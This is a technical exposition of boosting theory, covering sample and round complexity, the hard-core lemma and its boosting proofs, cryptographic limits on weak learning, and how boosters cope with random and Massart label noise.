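The γ-VC dimension V of H gives a lower bound on the number of examples a booster needs. Let P be a set of V points such that every labelling of P is weakly learnable using H. A booster that works for all such targets must be able to learn arbitrary labels on P, so it needs on the order of (V + ln(1/δ))/ε examples.

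Da Cunha and colleagues proved that a simple booster, BaggedAdaBoost, needs no more than this, except that V must be measured at a constant fraction of γ instead of at γ. It resamples the data with replacement on the order of ln(m/δ) times, runs AdaBoost on each resample until the margins are large, and takes a majority vote. Earlier general-purpose learners could match the lower bound exactly, but they need full knowledge of H and can be impractical to run, whereas BaggedAdaBoost only has to call the weak learner.

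The γ-VC dimension is never more than a constant times d/γ², and some classes reach this limit, which recovers the worst case of Larsen and Ritzert. For simple hypotheses it can be much smaller. One example is the decision stump, a commonly boosted rule that compares one feature of the data with a threshold. With k features, the VC dimension of decision stumps is about log k. If k is at most 1/γ², their γ-VC dimension is about √k/γ, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 features and γ = 0.01, this is 1,000, while the general bound, without constants and logarithms, gives 10,000. However, the γ-VC dimension grows with the number of features as √k, while the VC dimension grows only as log k, so a class of very simple rules can become much richer when boosted than its VC dimension suggests.

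### How many calls, and in what order

AdaBoost and boost-by-majority call the weak learner about ln(1/ε)/(2γ²) times to reach training error ε. Freund proved that no booster that works for all concept classes can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The reason is easiest to see with a weak learner whose hypotheses are right on each instance with probability 1/2 + γ, independently of one another. If the booster knows nothing else about the target, labeling an instance is like guessing which way a coin is biased from T flips. The majority is the best guess, and its probability of error falls roughly as exp(−2γ²T).

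These calls also have to happen one after another, because each new distribution depends on earlier hypotheses. Two papers limit how much time a booster can save by making many calls at once on different distributions. *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting* (2023) showed that using fewer than about ln(m)/γ rounds requires exponentially many calls. AdaBoost uses about ln(m)/γ² rounds, so this left room for some saving. *The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting* (2024) showed that using fewer than about 1/γ² rounds requires a number of calls exponential in d.

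Da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Larsen (2024), in *Optimal Parallelization of Boosting*, determined the trade-off almost completely. If a booster uses p rounds with t simultaneous calls in each, then over nearly the whole range

p·ln t ≈ d·ln(m)/γ².

Their algorithm draws many small subsamples from the current distribution and runs the weak learner on all of them in parallel. By chance, some subsamples also represent the distributions that the next few boosting steps will produce. The booster can test the hypotheses from those subsamples and use them without calling the weak learner again. The chance of finding such subsamples falls quickly as they have to cover more steps, so reducing the number of rounds by a factor of R takes about exp(dR) simultaneous calls, up to a constant in the exponent. For d = 10 and R = 10, exp(dR) is about 10⁴³.

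Freund's lower bound on calls to the weak learner uses a very artificial class, in which the only target for each input length is a random function. *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes* (Prairie and Tan, 2026) avoids this bound for classes with more structure. Its booster changes the target as well as, or instead of, the distribution. It groups the examples into blocks of k, labels each block with the XOR of its k labels (1 if an odd number of them are 1), and runs the weak learner on the blocks. The method works if the XOR of k copies of a target, each applied to its own input, is also in the class.

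The XOR of several labels is much harder to predict than a single label. A hypothesis that is wrong on 10% of labels, independently, predicts the XOR of ten labels with only 55% accuracy, and the XOR of twenty with 50.6%. A hypothesis with even a small advantage over random guessing on the XOR must therefore contain a lot of information about the original target. Prairie and Tan recover it with list decoding, a technique from error-correcting codes. The decoder turns the weak hypothesis into a short list of candidates, at least one of which is accurate, and the booster uses fresh examples to find a good one.

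For any advantage γ, the number of calls is then on the order of log(1/ε), without the factor 1/γ². Each call uses more resources because the weak learner has to handle inputs about log(1/γ) times as long. The booster also needs a single batch of log(1/ε)/γ² additional examples, up to logarithmic factors.

A version for the uniform distribution calls the weak learner only once, with longer blocks, and needs it to work only on uniformly distributed inputs. Its proof uses the weak learner's guarantee on a target function that the booster constructs, rather than on a reweighted distribution. This does not contradict the gap between weak and strong learning for monotone functions under the uniform distribution, because the XOR of monotone functions is generally not monotone. The method applies to polynomial-size formulas and circuits, because XORs of the required length add little to their size.

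## What boosting implies about classes that cannot be learned

Schapire's theorem that weak learning implies strong learning also gives a way to prove hardness. If no efficient algorithm can learn a class to 99.9% accuracy, then the class has no efficient weak learner either. Schapire drew this conclusion in 1990 with an important qualification, "for some distribution".

### The order of the quantifiers

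If a class has no efficient weak learner, then for every efficient algorithm and every polynomial p, there is a target and a distribution on which the algorithm does not reliably reach an advantage of 1/p(n). The target and distribution may differ from one algorithm to another. An algorithm that fails on one distribution may still reach this advantage on others, including one where 99.9% accuracy is out of reach.

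In Kearns's residue example with 90% of the weight on the giveaway points, an efficient learner can reach 95% accuracy but not 99.9%. The failure at 99.9% means that the learner can only guess on some distribution, not necessarily the original one. The distribution that leaves out the giveaway points is an example.

Running a booster is a way to find a distribution on which a supposed weak learner fails. If the final hypothesis is inaccurate, then unless the sampling was unlucky, the learner returned a hypothesis with too small an advantage on at least one call. The booster built the distribution for that call from the learner's earlier hypotheses.

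The argument works only if the learner may output any efficiently evaluatable hypothesis. It fails for proper learning of three-term DNF formulas, where the hypothesis must also be a three-term DNF formula. Strong proper learning is NP-hard, but Schapire described a proper weak learner. If one label is clearly more common in the sample, the learner always predicts that label. Otherwise, it considers every OR of at most three literals that accepts all the positive examples, and returns the one that accepts the fewest negative examples. This OR is a three-term formula, and its advantage is on the order of 1/n³. Boosting would combine many such formulas into a vote, which is no longer a three-term formula.

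The argument also depends on having only two labels. Suppose the labels are 0, 1 and 2, where 2 is easy to recognise but 0 and 1 are hard to tell apart. A learner that recognises the 2s and flips a coin for the rest is right at least half the time on every distribution, well above the one third that random guessing achieves. Yet no booster can improve it when the distribution contains only examples labelled 0 or 1. Schapire therefore required a weak learner to be right slightly more than half the time, for any number of labels.

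### Extending the trapdoor theorem to weak learning

Kearns and Valiant's general trapdoor theorem rules out only strong learning, and boosting extends it to weak learning. In the earlier example of 1,000-bit messages, each bit's hypothesis must be 99.99% accurate. If a weak learner for the class of decryption bits had 51% accuracy on every distribution, an attacker could boost it to break the scheme. She encrypts messages of her own choice, so she knows every label and can reweight the examples as a booster requires. For each bit, about 46,000 rounds of AdaBoost bring the training error below 0.01%, and with a large enough sample the accuracy on new ciphertexts is roughly the same. All 1,000 bits take about 46 million calls to the weak learner, which is a lot of work but still polynomial. A class that contains the decryption bits of any trapdoor scheme therefore has no efficient weak learner.

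For RSA, Kearns and Valiant had reached this conclusion without boosting, by using the theorem of Alexi and colleagues on the last bit of the message. Their argument needs a difficult proof specific to RSA, but it gives a stronger result, because it shows that every efficient learner fails on one specific kind of target, the last bit, and one specific distribution, the ciphertexts of random messages.

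Boosting cannot identify the distribution in this way. For example, a scheme with 1,000-bit messages might produce ciphertexts that reveal each bit independently with probability 98% and completely hide it otherwise. A learner can predict any given bit with 99% accuracy, but an attacker who guesses the hidden bits recovers the whole message only about once in 23,000 attempts. The trapdoor theorem and its extension by boosting both apply, but the extension concerns distributions that concentrate on the 2% of ciphertexts that hide the bit. A learner can still predict the bit with 99% accuracy on ordinary ciphertexts.

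### Running AdaBoost on RSA labels

AdaBoost can run on any labelled sample, including one from a class that nobody can learn. One such sample comes from encrypting 1,000 random messages with an RSA key that has a 2,048-bit modulus. Each example is a ciphertext with its repeated squares, about 4.2 million bits per example, and the label is the last bit of the message. The weak learner returns the input bit, or negated input bit, that agrees best with the weighted labels.

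If RSA is secure, no efficient rule has a noticeable advantage on new ciphertexts. The assumption does not provide a specific number, so suppose that the true advantage in each round is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one part in a trillion. The bound on AdaBoost's training error, exp(−2γ²T), falls below 1/1,000 after

T = ln(1,000)/(2γ²) = 3.45 × 2⁸⁰ ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ rounds.

At a billion rounds per second, this would take about 130 million years. The boosting theorem still holds, but its guarantee has no practical use when the advantage is this small.

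In practice the training error would reach zero much sooner, because some rules fit a small sample by chance. Consider a rule chosen before anyone sees the m examples. Its true accuracy is so close to one half that its successes are like m coin flips. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its advantage on the sample is at least t is at most exp(−2mt²). With n input bits and their negations there are 2n rules, so the expected number of rules that reach t is at most 2n·exp(−2mt²). This falls to 1 when

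t = √(ln(2n)/(2m)).

If the bits behave like independent coin flips, the best rule's advantage will be close to t. For 4.2 million bits and 1,000 examples, t is 0.089, so the first hypothesis is right on about 59% of the sample, though on only 50% of new ciphertexts.

AdaBoost then changes the weights on the examples, but chance advantages remain under any weights it can produce. A vote in which each bit's weight is its correlation with the labels in the sample shows why. Each training example's label adds 1/m per bit to the vote for that label, or n/m = 4,200 units in total. The other 999 examples add random noise with a standard deviation of about √(n/m), or 65 units, so the vote is right on every training example. A typical weight is about 0.8/√m, so the total voting weight is about 0.8n/√m, and the margin on each example is about 1.25/√m, or 0.04.

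By the minimax theorem that Hsu used, a vote with this margin exists only if every weighting of the sample has a rule whose advantage is at least half the margin. Allowing for the noise, the weak learner can always find a rule with an advantage of at least 0.018. AdaBoost therefore fits all 1,000 labels within about 10,700 rounds. But its vote is an efficiently computable rule, so if it did noticeably better than guessing on new ciphertexts, it would break RSA.

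The bounds on true error do not contradict this. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, their main term for a finite set H of rules is ln|H|/(γ²m). Here |H| is 2n, and the chance advantage satisfies γ² = ln(2n)/(2m), so the term equals 2 for any number of bits and examples. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 2 is uninformative. The smaller advantages in later rounds raise the bound further.

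Such a bound is useful only if the observed advantage is well above what chance produces. In the earlier medical example, with 200 rules and 27,100 patients, the chance advantage is about 0.01 and the true advantage is ten times larger. The RSA sample would need about 10²⁵ ciphertexts for the chance advantage to fall to the level of a true advantage of 2⁻⁴⁰.

### Short hypotheses and pattern languages

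Schapire also used boosting to show that every learnable class has short hypotheses. Fixing any strong learner's error at 1/4 gives a weak learner whose hypotheses have a fixed polynomial size. The number of these hypotheses needed to reach error ε by boosting grows only polynomially in log(1/ε), so the combined hypothesis stays short even when the original learner's hypotheses would have grown in proportion to 1/ε. The memory required also grows only polynomially in log(1/ε), which is far less than storing the sample would take.

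The same method compresses data. Running the boosted learner on the uniform distribution over m labelled examples, with ε below 1/m, forces the hypothesis to fit every example. With AdaBoost and an advantage of 1/4, a million examples take 111 rounds and a billion take 166, so a thousand times more data makes the hypothesis only 50% longer. This is a partial converse to the Occam's razor theorem, by which short consistent hypotheses imply learnability.

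The vote that fitted the RSA labels does not compress them. Naming one of 8.4 million rules takes 23 bits, so describing a vote of 10,700 rules takes up to about 246,000 bits, while the labels themselves take only 1,000.

Schapire then applied the compression result to the set of all 2ⁿ instances. Since log(2ⁿ) is n, any target in a learnable class must have a polynomial-size hypothesis that is correct on every instance, and one can convert this hypothesis into a circuit. A class whose rules have no polynomial-size circuits is therefore unlearnable. The definition of learning alone did not exclude these classes, because it allows hypotheses to grow polynomially in 1/ε, and at ε = 2⁻ⁿ such a hypothesis could be exponentially large.

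Schapire's main example was the class of pattern languages, which Dana Angluin and others had studied. A pattern is a string of symbols and variables, such as x0x. Its language contains every string formed by replacing each variable with a non-empty string, using the same string wherever that variable occurs. The pattern x0x matches 11011, with x = 11, but not 11010. When a pattern has many variables, testing for a match may mean trying a huge number of ways to divide the string.

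Schapire showed that learning pattern languages is as hard as learning nondeterministic circuits, which accept an input if some setting of additional bits makes them accept. If some polynomial-size nondeterministic circuits have no equivalent ordinary circuits of polynomial size (NP/poly ≠ P/poly), pattern languages cannot be learned, whatever form the hypotheses take. This was the first representation-independent hardness result that did not rely on a cryptographic assumption.

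The result relies on rules that are hard to evaluate even for someone who knows them, so it does not replace the cryptographic results. Kearns and Valiant called classes of such rules "unfair" as learning problems. Boolean formulas and automata are easy to evaluate, so the compression argument does not show that they are hard to learn.

Compression also implies a result about single functions. Suppose that no family of polynomial-size circuits computes f. Schapire proved that, for any polynomials p and q, there are infinitely many input lengths n for which some distribution makes f hard to predict: no circuit of size q(n) has an advantage of 1/p(n) over random guessing. Otherwise, an exhaustive search would find a circuit slightly more accurate than guessing for every distribution, and boosting would combine these circuits into a polynomial-size circuit that computes f exactly. The search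 would take exponential time, but the argument only concerns the size of the final circuit.

The order of quantifiers is stronger here than it is for learners, because a single distribution is hard for all small circuits. However, that distribution might be concentrated on a tiny part of the domain.

### The hard-core lemma

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo proved that the hard distribution can cover a sizeable part of the domain if the function is somewhat hard on average. Suppose that every circuit with at most s gates computes f incorrectly on at least a fraction ε of n-bit inputs. Different circuits may be wrong on different inputs, but Impagliazzo's hard-core lemma states that there is a single set of inputs, the hard-core set, on which every somewhat smaller circuit does little better than guessing.

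Kumar (2025), in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma*, gives the version with the smallest known loss of circuit size. For any advantage γ, there is a set H that contains at least a constant times ε of all inputs, on which every circuit of size

s′ = constant × γ²s/log(1/ε)

is right at most a fraction 1/2 + γ of the time. If, for example, every circuit of size s is wrong on at least 1% of inputs, then a set containing on the order of 1% of inputs looks almost random to all circuits of size s′.

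Klivans and Servedio showed in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets* that Impagliazzo's proof is a boosting algorithm. The proof replaces the set H with a measure M, which gives each input a weight between 0 and 1. The density of M is its average weight, and dividing the weights by their sum gives a probability distribution over inputs. Including each input x with probability M(x) turns the measure into a hard-core set of about the same density.

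Suppose the lemma is false. Then for every measure of density at least ε, some circuit of size s′ is right more than a fraction 1/2 + γ of the time on the corresponding distribution. These circuits serve as the weak hypotheses. Let L(x) be the number of circuits so far that are right on x, minus the number that are wrong. Rubinfeld and Forbes (2012), in *Lecture 21*, write the weights in a form equivalent to this:

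- M(x) = 1 if L(x) ≤ 0
- M(x) = 1 − εγL(x) if L(x) is between 0 and 1/(εγ)
- M(x) = 0 if L(x) ≥ 1/(εγ)

The booster starts by giving every input weight 1. In each round it takes a circuit that does well on the current measure and updates the weights, and it stops when the measure's density falls below ε. The majority vote of these circuits is then wrong on less than an ε fraction of inputs, because every input it gets wrong has weight 1. If the circuit for the vote has at most s gates, this contradicts the assumption that f is hard.

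We still need to show that the booster stops soon enough. For a given input, let Φ be the area under the weight curve between 0 and the current lead L, counted as negative if L is negative. Φ starts at 0 and never exceeds 1/(2εγ), the area of a triangle with height 1 and base 1/(εγ). The curve is never steeper than εγ, so a correct vote raises Φ by at least M − εγ/2 and a wrong vote lowers it by at most M + εγ/2.

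Now average over all inputs. The new circuit has an advantage of at least γ on a measure of density at least ε, so the correct votes outweigh the wrong ones by at least 2εγ. The average of Φ therefore rises by at least 2εγ − εγ/2 = 1.5εγ per round, and the number of rounds is at most

(1/(2εγ)) / (1.5εγ) = 1/(3ε²γ²).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, boosting takes about 333,000 rounds. The final circuit is about 333,000 times larger than each weak circuit, so this proof yields a hard-core set only for circuits of size about s/333,000.

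### Why the booster must be smooth

The proof assumes a slightly accurate circuit only for measures of density at least ε. In the corresponding distributions, no input is more than 1/ε times as likely as under the uniform distribution. A booster that stays within such a limit is called smooth. If a booster put more weight on an input, the assumption would not guarantee a circuit for the next round. The hard distribution could then be confined to a few inputs, as in Schapire's earlier theorem.

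AdaBoost is not smooth. If its hypotheses have error 0.4, each mistake multiplies an input's weight by 1.25, so an input misclassified 50 times in a row has about 70,000 times its original weight. The limit for a smooth booster with ε = 0.01 is 100 times. Bshouty and Gavinsky, in *On Boosting with Polynomially Bounded Distributions*, made AdaBoost smooth by hiding overweight inputs from the weak learner and treating them as correctly classified. If an input counts as overweight when its weight exceeds η times its original probability, the overweight inputs in any round have a total original probability below 1/η, so the change adds at most T/η to the final error after T rounds.

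Klivans and Servedio showed that any smooth booster gives a proof of a version of the hard-core lemma. The number of rounds determines how much smaller the circuits must be, and the limit on the weights determines the density of the hard-core set. By combining two of Freund's boosters, they greatly reduced the loss of circuit size in exchange for a slightly smaller set. Kale's *Boosting and hard-core set constructions* (2007) matched their parameters with a simpler booster, and *The Uniform Hardcore Lemma via Approximate Bregman Projections*, by Barak, Hardt and Kale, then removed the loss of density. Thomas Holenstein had by then obtained the best possible density, 2ε. The density cannot be higher in general, because guessing at random on a fraction 2ε of inputs and being right on the rest gives an error of ε. The table leaves out constant factors.

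| Proof | Density of the hard-core set | Circuit size s′ |
|---|---|---|
| Impagliazzo (1995) | ε | ε²γ²s |
| Klivans and Servedio | ε/log(1/ε) | γ²s/log(1/ε) |
| Holenstein (2005) | 2ε | γ²s/n |
| Barak and colleagues | ε | γ²s/log(1/ε) |

Barak and colleagues' booster lowers the weights of correctly classified inputs by a constant factor, much as AdaBoost does. If the density then falls below ε, it multiplies all the weights by the smallest number that restores the density, capping each weight at 1. For example, if four inputs have weights 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 and the required density is 0.5, multiplying by 2.5 and capping the first weight gives 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The first input's probability falls from 71% to 50%, the highest that this density allows. The booster needs on the order of log(1/ε)/γ² rounds, the same as AdaBoost.

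Their result also has an algorithmic form. If an efficient algorithm can produce, for every measure of density ε, a circuit that is slightly more accurate than guessing, then another efficient algorithm can produce a circuit that is right on all but a fraction ε of inputs. Smooth boosters also help when a weak learner works only on distributions close to uniform, as in learning DNF formulas with membership queries.

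Boosting that uses only smooth distributions can require more examples. In *The sample complexity of smooth boosting and the tightness of the hardcore theorem*, Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) constructed classes that can be weakly learned from m examples on every smooth distribution but need about m/γ² examples, up to logarithmic factors, for 99% accuracy on the uniform distribution. If m examples suffice for weak learning on every distribution, smooth or not, then on the order of m/γ examples are enough for 99% accuracy, although the known method with this guarantee is not efficient.

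### Whether the loss of circuit size is necessary

Every proof by boosting loses circuit size, because the final circuit contains many weak ones. Freund's lower bound on the number of weak hypotheses shows that such a proof cannot improve on the factor γ²/log(1/ε). Luca Trevisan asked whether every proof of the hard-core lemma must have this loss, or only proofs by boosting. Blanc and colleagues proved that the factor γ² is unavoidable for constant ε.

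Blanc and colleagues began with the majority function on k bits, measuring a rule's size by the number of bits it reads instead of by circuit size. A rule that reads half of the bits is right on less than 80% of inputs. Yet on any set that contains a constant fraction of all inputs, some single bit predicts the majority with an advantage on the order of 1/√k. If γ is 1/√k, a rule that reads γ²k = 1 bit is therefore enough for advantage γ, so no set of that size is hard-core even for rules this small. They then replaced each bit with a function that requires a large circuit, which gives a corresponding result about circuit size.

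Kumar found a shorter proof that covers almost all the parameters of interest. The target is a random function of the first k input bits, so an exact circuit is essentially a table of 2ᵏ random labels. A smaller table can store only the majority label of each block of 100 entries. It is a hundredth as long, and it is right about 54% of the time because chance makes the labels in a typical block slightly unbalanced. In general, an advantage of γ requires a table γ² times as long as the original, up to a constant factor. Simple rules could fit the RSA labels because of the same square-root effect.

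Someone could choose the hard-core set after seeing the function, so that the labels in each block balance exactly. Kumar therefore combines the function with a pseudorandom mask that a small circuit can compute. For some choice of mask, enough of the blocks are unbalanced again, whatever the set. The circuit predicts the masked labels and then removes the mask. How the loss must depend on ε is still open.

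### Hard-core sets from calibrated forecasts

Research on the fairness of predictions led to another proof of the hard-core lemma. A predictor assigns each input a probability that its label is 1. It is calibrated if these probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that, for example, 30% of the inputs assigned a probability of 30% have the label 1. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within every group in a given collection. The proof uses the groups that small circuits can pick out.

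*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) divides the domain into pieces according to the forecast of a multicalibrated predictor. On a piece where 30% of the labels are 1, small circuits cannot tell the labels from flips of a coin that lands on 1 with probability 30%. If each input labelled 1 has weight 1 and each input labelled 0 has weight 3/7, both labels have the same total weight, and small circuits can do little better than guess between them. These weights define a measure whose density within the piece is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, twice the share of the rarer label.

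This works for any function, hard or not. If the function is hard, the rarer label's share must average at least ε over the pieces, because otherwise predicting the more common label in each piece would have an error below ε. Combining the local measures then gives Holenstein's density of 2ε.

Multicalibration can require combining a very large number of small circuits. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) gives the number for the 2023 construction as up to the order of 1/(γ¹²ε⁶), correcting a lower figure in the earlier paper. It reaches the same density with on the order of 1/(γ²ε²) circuits, using a predictor that only has to be calibrated over the whole domain and correct on average within each group, with more weight on inputs whose forecasts are close to 50%. Ignoring constants, for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, this reduces the number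 of circuits from 10²⁴ to 10⁶.

*Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, November 2026) restates the lemma in terms of noise. It considers how many labels one must flip at random, rather than how to reweight the inputs, before small circuits can't tell the labels from coin flips. Given a hard-core set of density 2ε, one can replace the labels outside it with coin flips, which changes half of them, or a fraction 1/2 − ε of all labels. The harder a function is to predict, the less noise it takes to make its labels look random to small circuits, and the last bit of an RSA message needs essentially none.

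This approach also explains the factor of 2. Suppose labels are 1 or −1, and c(x) is a weighted sum of the outputs of small circuits. The hinge loss on an input with label y is 1 − y·c(x), or zero if that is negative. If we predict 1 when c(x) is above a threshold chosen at random between −1 and 1, the chance of a mistake is at most half the hinge loss. So if every such prediction rule is wrong on at least a fraction ε of inputs, the average hinge loss is at least 2ε. Gopalan and colleagues proved that the smallest possible hinge loss, plus a penalty for large weights in the sum, exactly equals the greatest possible density of a hard-core measure, so that density is at least 2ε. They also showed that a single predictor, built with multicalibration, gives nearly optimal noise for many measures of error at once.

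## Cryptographic limits on boosting with noisy labels

The boosters described so far assume that every label is correct, but real data contain mistakes. In 1990 Schapire asked whether boosting could cope with them. Wrong labels particularly harm a booster because it keeps raising the weight of the examples its hypotheses get wrong, which always include mislabelled ones.

Suppose that 10% of the labels in a sample are wrong and that AdaBoost's first hypothesis is the target itself. AdaBoost's usual reweighting then gives the mislabelled examples half the total weight, and a weak learner that beats random guessing on the new distribution has to return a hypothesis worse than the one AdaBoost already has. Thomas Dietterich and others found in experiments that AdaBoost often performs poorly on noisy data.

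### Random noise

In the simplest model, random classification noise, the example oracle flips each label independently with a fixed probability η < 1/2, called the noise rate. The learner still has to predict the true labels.

Noise of this kind does not seriously hinder learning by itself, because its effect on averages is predictable. If a fraction p of the instances is positive and the noise rate is η, the fraction labelled 1 is p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η. If 38% of the labels are 1 and the noise rate is 20%, a learner can work out that 30% of the instances are positive. In 1998 Kearns showed that any class that can be learned from estimates of such probabilities alone, without looking at individual examples, can also be learned with random noise at any rate below one half.

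A booster must succeed with any weak learner for any class, so it cannot rely on the structure of a particular class. In *Boosting in the Presence of Noise*, Kalai and Servedio gave a booster that brings the error as close as desired to the noise rate η, and proved that if one-way functions exist, no efficient black-box booster can get below η. Given noisy examples from any distribution, at any noise rate below one half, their weak learner must produce a hypothesis that agrees with the true labels with probability at least 1/2 + γ.

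Both results come from the observation that, to learn anything, the booster has to supply a distribution on which positive and negative instances are about equally common. If 80% of the instances are positive and γ is 0.1, for example, the weak learner may return the hypothesis "always 1", which is useless to the booster.

Kalai and Servedio adapted a booster by Mansour and McAllester that builds a branching program, which is like a decision tree except that branches can merge. At each leaf, the booster balances the examples that reach it, runs the weak learner on them, and uses the resulting hypothesis to split the leaf in two. If a fraction p of the instances at a leaf is positive, the leaf's uncertainty is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is at least twice the error made by giving the whole leaf its more common label. Splitting a leaf with a hypothesis of advantage γ multiplies the uncertainty by at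 most √(1 − 4γ²), the same factor as in the analysis of AdaBoost. Merging similar leaves keeps the program from growing exponentially.

Balancing is easy when the labels are correct, but with noise it takes two steps. Suppose the noise rate is 10% and 30 of every 100 instances at a leaf are positive.

| | Positives labelled 1 | Positives labelled 0 | Negatives labelled 1 | Negatives labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
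| At the start | 27 | 3 | 7 | 63 |
| After discarding two thirds of the 0s | 27 | 1 | 7 | 21 |
| After changing 17.6% of the 1s to 0s | 22.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 22.2 |

Discarding examples leaves 28 positives and 28 negatives, but far more of the negatives have wrong labels. Deliberately changing some labels evens out the error rates. The weak learner's data then has ordinary random noise at a rate of 20.6%, so its guarantee applies.

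The noise rate after balancing is η(1 − p)/(p + η − 2pη), which rises to one half as p falls to η. For a small tolerance τ, the booster therefore stops splitting a leaf once the rarer class makes up at most η + τ/2 of it, and labels it with the more common class. These leaves have error at most η + τ/2. Further splitting reduces the other leaves' contribution to the error below τ/2, so the total error is at most η + τ. The running time is polynomial in 1/γ, 1/τ and 1/(1 − 2η).

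### Why a black-box booster cannot go below the noise rate

Suppose the noise rate is still 10% but only 8% of the instances are positive. Of 1,000 examples, 72 are positives labelled 1 and 92 are negatives labelled 1. Even if the booster discards every example labelled 0, only 72 of the remaining 164, or 43.9%, are positive. The hypothesis "always 0" is still correct on more than half of these examples, so a weak learner may keep returning it.

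To turn this into a proof, Kalai and Servedio had to stop the booster from learning the target without the weak learner's help. They took the targets from a family of biased pseudorandom functions. Each function f outputs 1 on a fraction p of inputs, where p is slightly below η, and otherwise looks random to any efficient test. Each concept class contains just one of these functions. The weak learner for a class can have f built into it, but the booster has to work for every class and gets no information about which class the target comes from.

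The weak learner gives away as little as it can:

1. It draws a large sample and makes a table of the instances that occur many times, each with the majority of its observed labels. Its default hypothesis uses the table where it can and answers 0 everywhere else.
2. It draws a second sample and counts the true positives that are not in the table.
3. If these make up a share of at least 1/2 − 3γ/2 of the second sample, it returns f. Otherwise it returns the default hypothesis.

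The booster might try to make the distribution balanced by putting half of the weight on each of two instances, which works if exactly one is positive. The table handles this case. Both instances occur so often that a majority vote reveals their true labels, so the weak learner can answer correctly without disclosing anything about f elsewhere.

This is a valid weak learner. With high probability the table is correct, so the default hypothesis errs only on positives outside it. If the probability of those positives is at most 1/2 − γ, the default is accurate enough. If it is higher, the count in the second sample will almost certainly reach the threshold, and the weak learner returns f, which makes no errors.

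It remains to show that the booster cannot trigger the third step. Until the weak learner returns f, it returns only default hypotheses, which the booster could have computed from its own examples, so the booster has only noisy examples of f. If f were truly random, every instance the booster could pass on would be one it had seen with label 1, seen with label 0, or never seen. With the figures above, the chances that the instance is positive are 43.9%, 1.0% and 8% respectively. The corresponding γ is 0.03, so the threshold is 45.4%. No mixture of such instances has an expected share of positives above 43.9%, and the chance of reaching 45.4% in a large sample is exponentially small. If the booster did much better with a pseudorandom f, then running it and counting the positives would distinguish f from a random function.

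The booster must therefore predict f from noisy examples alone. For a random function, no prediction at unseen points can have an error noticeably below p, which is 8% here. Kalai and Servedio set p = η − τ/2, so the booster cannot achieve an error of η − τ, or 6%. Since τ can be any positive constant, the limit on the error is the noise rate η.

The result needs some computational assumption, because a booster with exponential time could try every guess about which labels in its sample are wrong and run an ordinary booster on each corrected sample. The proof also requires the booster to treat the weak learner as a black box, because a booster that could inspect the weak learner's program would find f written there. Kalai and Servedio considered this a minor restriction, since all boosters they knew of worked this way.

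The limit disappears if the weak learner is not allowed to output a constant hypothesis. Kalai and Servedio define an okay learner as one whose balanced error, the average of its error rates on positives and on negatives, is at most 1/2 − γ. It must achieve this on noisy examples whose classes have not been balanced, though it gets more time when one class is rare. A constant hypothesis has a balanced error of exactly 1/2, so it does not qualify. The booster can then skip the balancing step and reach any desired accuracy on the true labels.

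The condition amounts to requiring a positive correlation with the target, which the usual definition does not require. If the target is "x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃", the hypothesis "NOT x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND NOT x₃" is right on 75% of uniformly random inputs, although it is wrong on every positive one. Its balanced error is 57%. Balancing the examples can convert a weak learner into an okay learner when the labels have no noise, but this conversion fails when they are noisy.

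### Boosters that minimise a convex loss

One negative result about the best-known boosters needs no cryptographic assumption. AdaBoost can be seen as choosing a weighted vote F to minimise the sum of exp(−yF(x)) over the sample, where the label y is 1 or −1. Other boosters replace the exponential with a different convex function that decreases to zero. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that at any noise rate above zero, every booster of this kind fails on some very simple sample. The result covers AdaBoost, LogitBoost and MadaBoost, although the last two penalise large mistakes less steeply and so might be expected to handle noise better.

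The sample has four points in the plane, all with true label 1. One is at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ), and two are at (γ, −γ), where γ is small. The two base hypotheses return the coordinates x₁ and x₂ as real numbers, so a vote has the form F = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. The vote F = x₁ classifies all four points correctly with a margin of at least γ, and without noise AdaBoost would find a vote that fits them.

Noise adds a copy of each point with the wrong label and a weight of η. For the point (1, 0), the loss on the wrong copy grows as exp(α₁), which keeps α₁ small. The other three points are so close to the origin that a small α₁ does little for them. Raising α₂ is cheap, and it helps the point at (γ, 5γ) five times as much as it hurts each point at (γ, −γ). For AdaBoost's loss with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the minimum is at about

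F = 1.13x₁ + 10.4x₂,

which is negative at (γ, −γ). The vote therefore misclassifies two of the four points. Its total loss is 3.46, while any vote that classifies all four correctly has a loss of at least 3.54.

Stopping early does not help, because one can rotate the points so that the booster reaches this minimum in its first round. Limiting the total voting weight in advance does not help either, because Long and Servedio give a different sample on which it fails. They also ran experiments with 21 yes-or-no features, where an equal vote of all the features matches every label before noise is added. With 10% of the labels flipped, the average training error after 100 rounds was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost.

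The theorem does not apply to boosters with a non-convex loss, such as boost-by-majority, or to boosters that build branching programs. At noise rates below one quarter, a branching-program booster can exceed 3/4 accuracy on these four points, which means it classifies all four correctly. The theorem also does not settle whether convex boosters tolerate noise at rates that shrink with γ.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the form of the hypothesis, a linear vote, rather than to the convex loss or the algorithm. The example supports this reading, since the vote must use the same pair of weights for all four points. Changing the form of the hypothesis does not avoid Kalai and Servedio's limit, which applies even when the booster can use any efficient hypothesis.

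### Massart noise

Random noise at a uniform rate is unrealistic. For example, a reader is more likely to mistake a handwritten "e" for an "a" than to misread a printed capital. In the Massart model, each instance x has its own flip rate η(x), which an adversary may set to any value up to η. The learner knows neither these rates nor which instances are noisy.

Research on this model measures error against the observed labels, so even the target has some error. OPT is the smallest error of any rule in the class. If 1% of instances have a flip rate of 10% and the rest have none, η is 10% but OPT is at most 0.1%. Ideally, a learner's error would be close to OPT.

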